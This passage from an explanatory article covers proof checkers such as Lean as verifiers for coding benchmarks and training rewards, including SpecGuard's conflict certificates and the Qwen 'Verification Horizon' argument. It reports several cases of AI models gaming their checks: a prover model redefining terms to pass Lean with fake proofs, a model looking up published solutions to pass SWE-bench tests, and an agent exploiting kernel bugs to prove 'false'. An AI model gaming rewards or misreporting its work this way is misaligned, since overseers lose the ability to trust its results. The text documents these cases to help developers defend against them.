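3. A third agent connects the two, so that Lean can run the function on each test's input and compare the result with what the test demands.
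4. The Lean kernel checks a proof that at least one result differs.

In one task, the web framework Django must print years with four digits. The function from step 1 turns the year 1 into "0001", while the altered test requires "001". Lean only has to compute the two strings and compare them. This proves that no program can match both the function and the translated tests, and anyone can recheck the proof without trusting the models that produced it.

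Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, so that each contradicted its description. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that took the majority of five verdicts from a language model. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Conflict found | Conflict proved | Declared free of conflict | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
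| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Judge | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms, but SpecGuard rarely approved a broken task, because it could return "inconclusive" where the judge guessed. A developer who also held back the inconclusive tasks would stop about 92% of the broken tasks and about 24% of the sound ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts but proved only 49.6%. Results were weaker on naturally occurring errors. Among 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard proved eight, found one more without a proof, approved one task and returned "inconclusive" for twelve.

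The theorem is about the Lean function and the translated tests, so it applies to the original task only if both translations, and the code connecting them, preserve the meaning. Lean can't check whether they do. A human auditor judged 52 of 60 certificates faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one certificate, for a plotting library, the conflict was real, but the Lean code couldn't represent a program that raises an error. The connecting code therefore reported a failed test regardless of what the test checked, and the kernel accepted a proof that never used the test's content.

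Biyani and Dvijotham traced 69% of 99 wrong verdicts to the connecting step, 20% to the function for the intended behaviour, 8% to the translated tests and none to Lean. They also note that 51 of the altered tests concern behaviour that the description never mentions, so the right answer is "inconclusive". With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard still issued certificates in 32% of runs on these tasks. These make up about 9% of all its certificates, and they count as successes because every test in the benchmark was altered.

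SpecGuard would not have caught Tan's cowbell task, because a correct program satisfies both the description and the contract's requirement that the result be at least 0, so there is no conflict to prove. Detecting a weak contract requires a stricter check that the contract and an independent formalisation of the description allow exactly the same behaviour. Biyani and Dvijotham ran such a comparison for another purpose, on 187 small tasks with contracts written by people. For 180 of them, Lean proved the generated specification equivalent to the human one. A proof of equivalence could replace the language model ratings that Tan's filter relied on, at least for small, self-contained problems.

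### The argument that no verifier lasts

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, argues more generally against relying on any one check. It argues that a verifier is only a proxy for what people want, which they often can't state fully until they see a counterexample. Training widens the gap between the proxy and what people want because the model learns to exploit it. The paper concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers.

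The Qwen team wants a verifier to be practical to run at the scale of training, faithful to the user's intent, and robust against exploitation by the model being trained. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly robust, but they cover little of the intent. Judgements by language models are also practical and more faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

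The paper's results with tests support the case for updating. The team had already removed later code changes from the tasks' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Even so, the model searched for the published solution in some attempts, and these passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for attempts in general. After the team added a check on task quality and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, the share of tasks solved by cheating across three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

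None of the paper's four verifiers is a proof checker. The most relevant passage is a footnote on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem hardly limits a proof checker, which only checks the proof supplied with a program and rejects programs without one, including some correct ones.

Proof checkers use little enough compute for training, as Tan's 200,000 calls show, and they are robust about the statement they check. If the contract for the largest-number method is complete, a more capable model has no extra loopholes to find in it. But much of what people ask of coding agents, such as a web page that looks good and is easy to use, has no complete contract. For those tasks the argument applies in full, and developers would have to keep revising the contract rather than the kernel.

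### Exploits of the checker

The software around a kernel can also be wrong, and models in training have found such errors. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained to write Lean proofs, whose reward required the code to pass Lean and the main theorem to stay unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file. A model asked to prove that a list is sorted could, for example, redefine "sorted".

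The result was severe reward hacking. After 100 training steps, Lean accepted the model's answers to 1,003 of 1,024 problems, but many of them were fake proofs. The developers fixed the reward and resumed training from step 80. By step 96, Lean accepted only 715 answers, but a larger share of the model's answers were valid proofs, so the acceptance rate alone was a misleading measure of progress.

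Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an error in Lean itself. In versions before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another model trained with Lean, depended on this error. Another command, `native_decide`, requires trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding or restricting `native_decide`, listing the axioms behind each proof, and using the strictest available checks in the reward.

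The kernel has had errors too. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems, which OpenAI had reported after using AI to attack the system. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two proofs of "false". Since every statement follows from "false", a model that found such a bug during training could prove any statement and collect every reward.

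Bugs in the kernel are easier to deal with than a weak contract. The kernel is one program, so fixing it protects every task, whereas each new task needs its own correct contract. The paper suggests keeping the kernel small enough for people to check, proving it correct, or running each proof through a second, independent checker. With a second checker, the model is rewarded for a false proof only if both checkers accept it.
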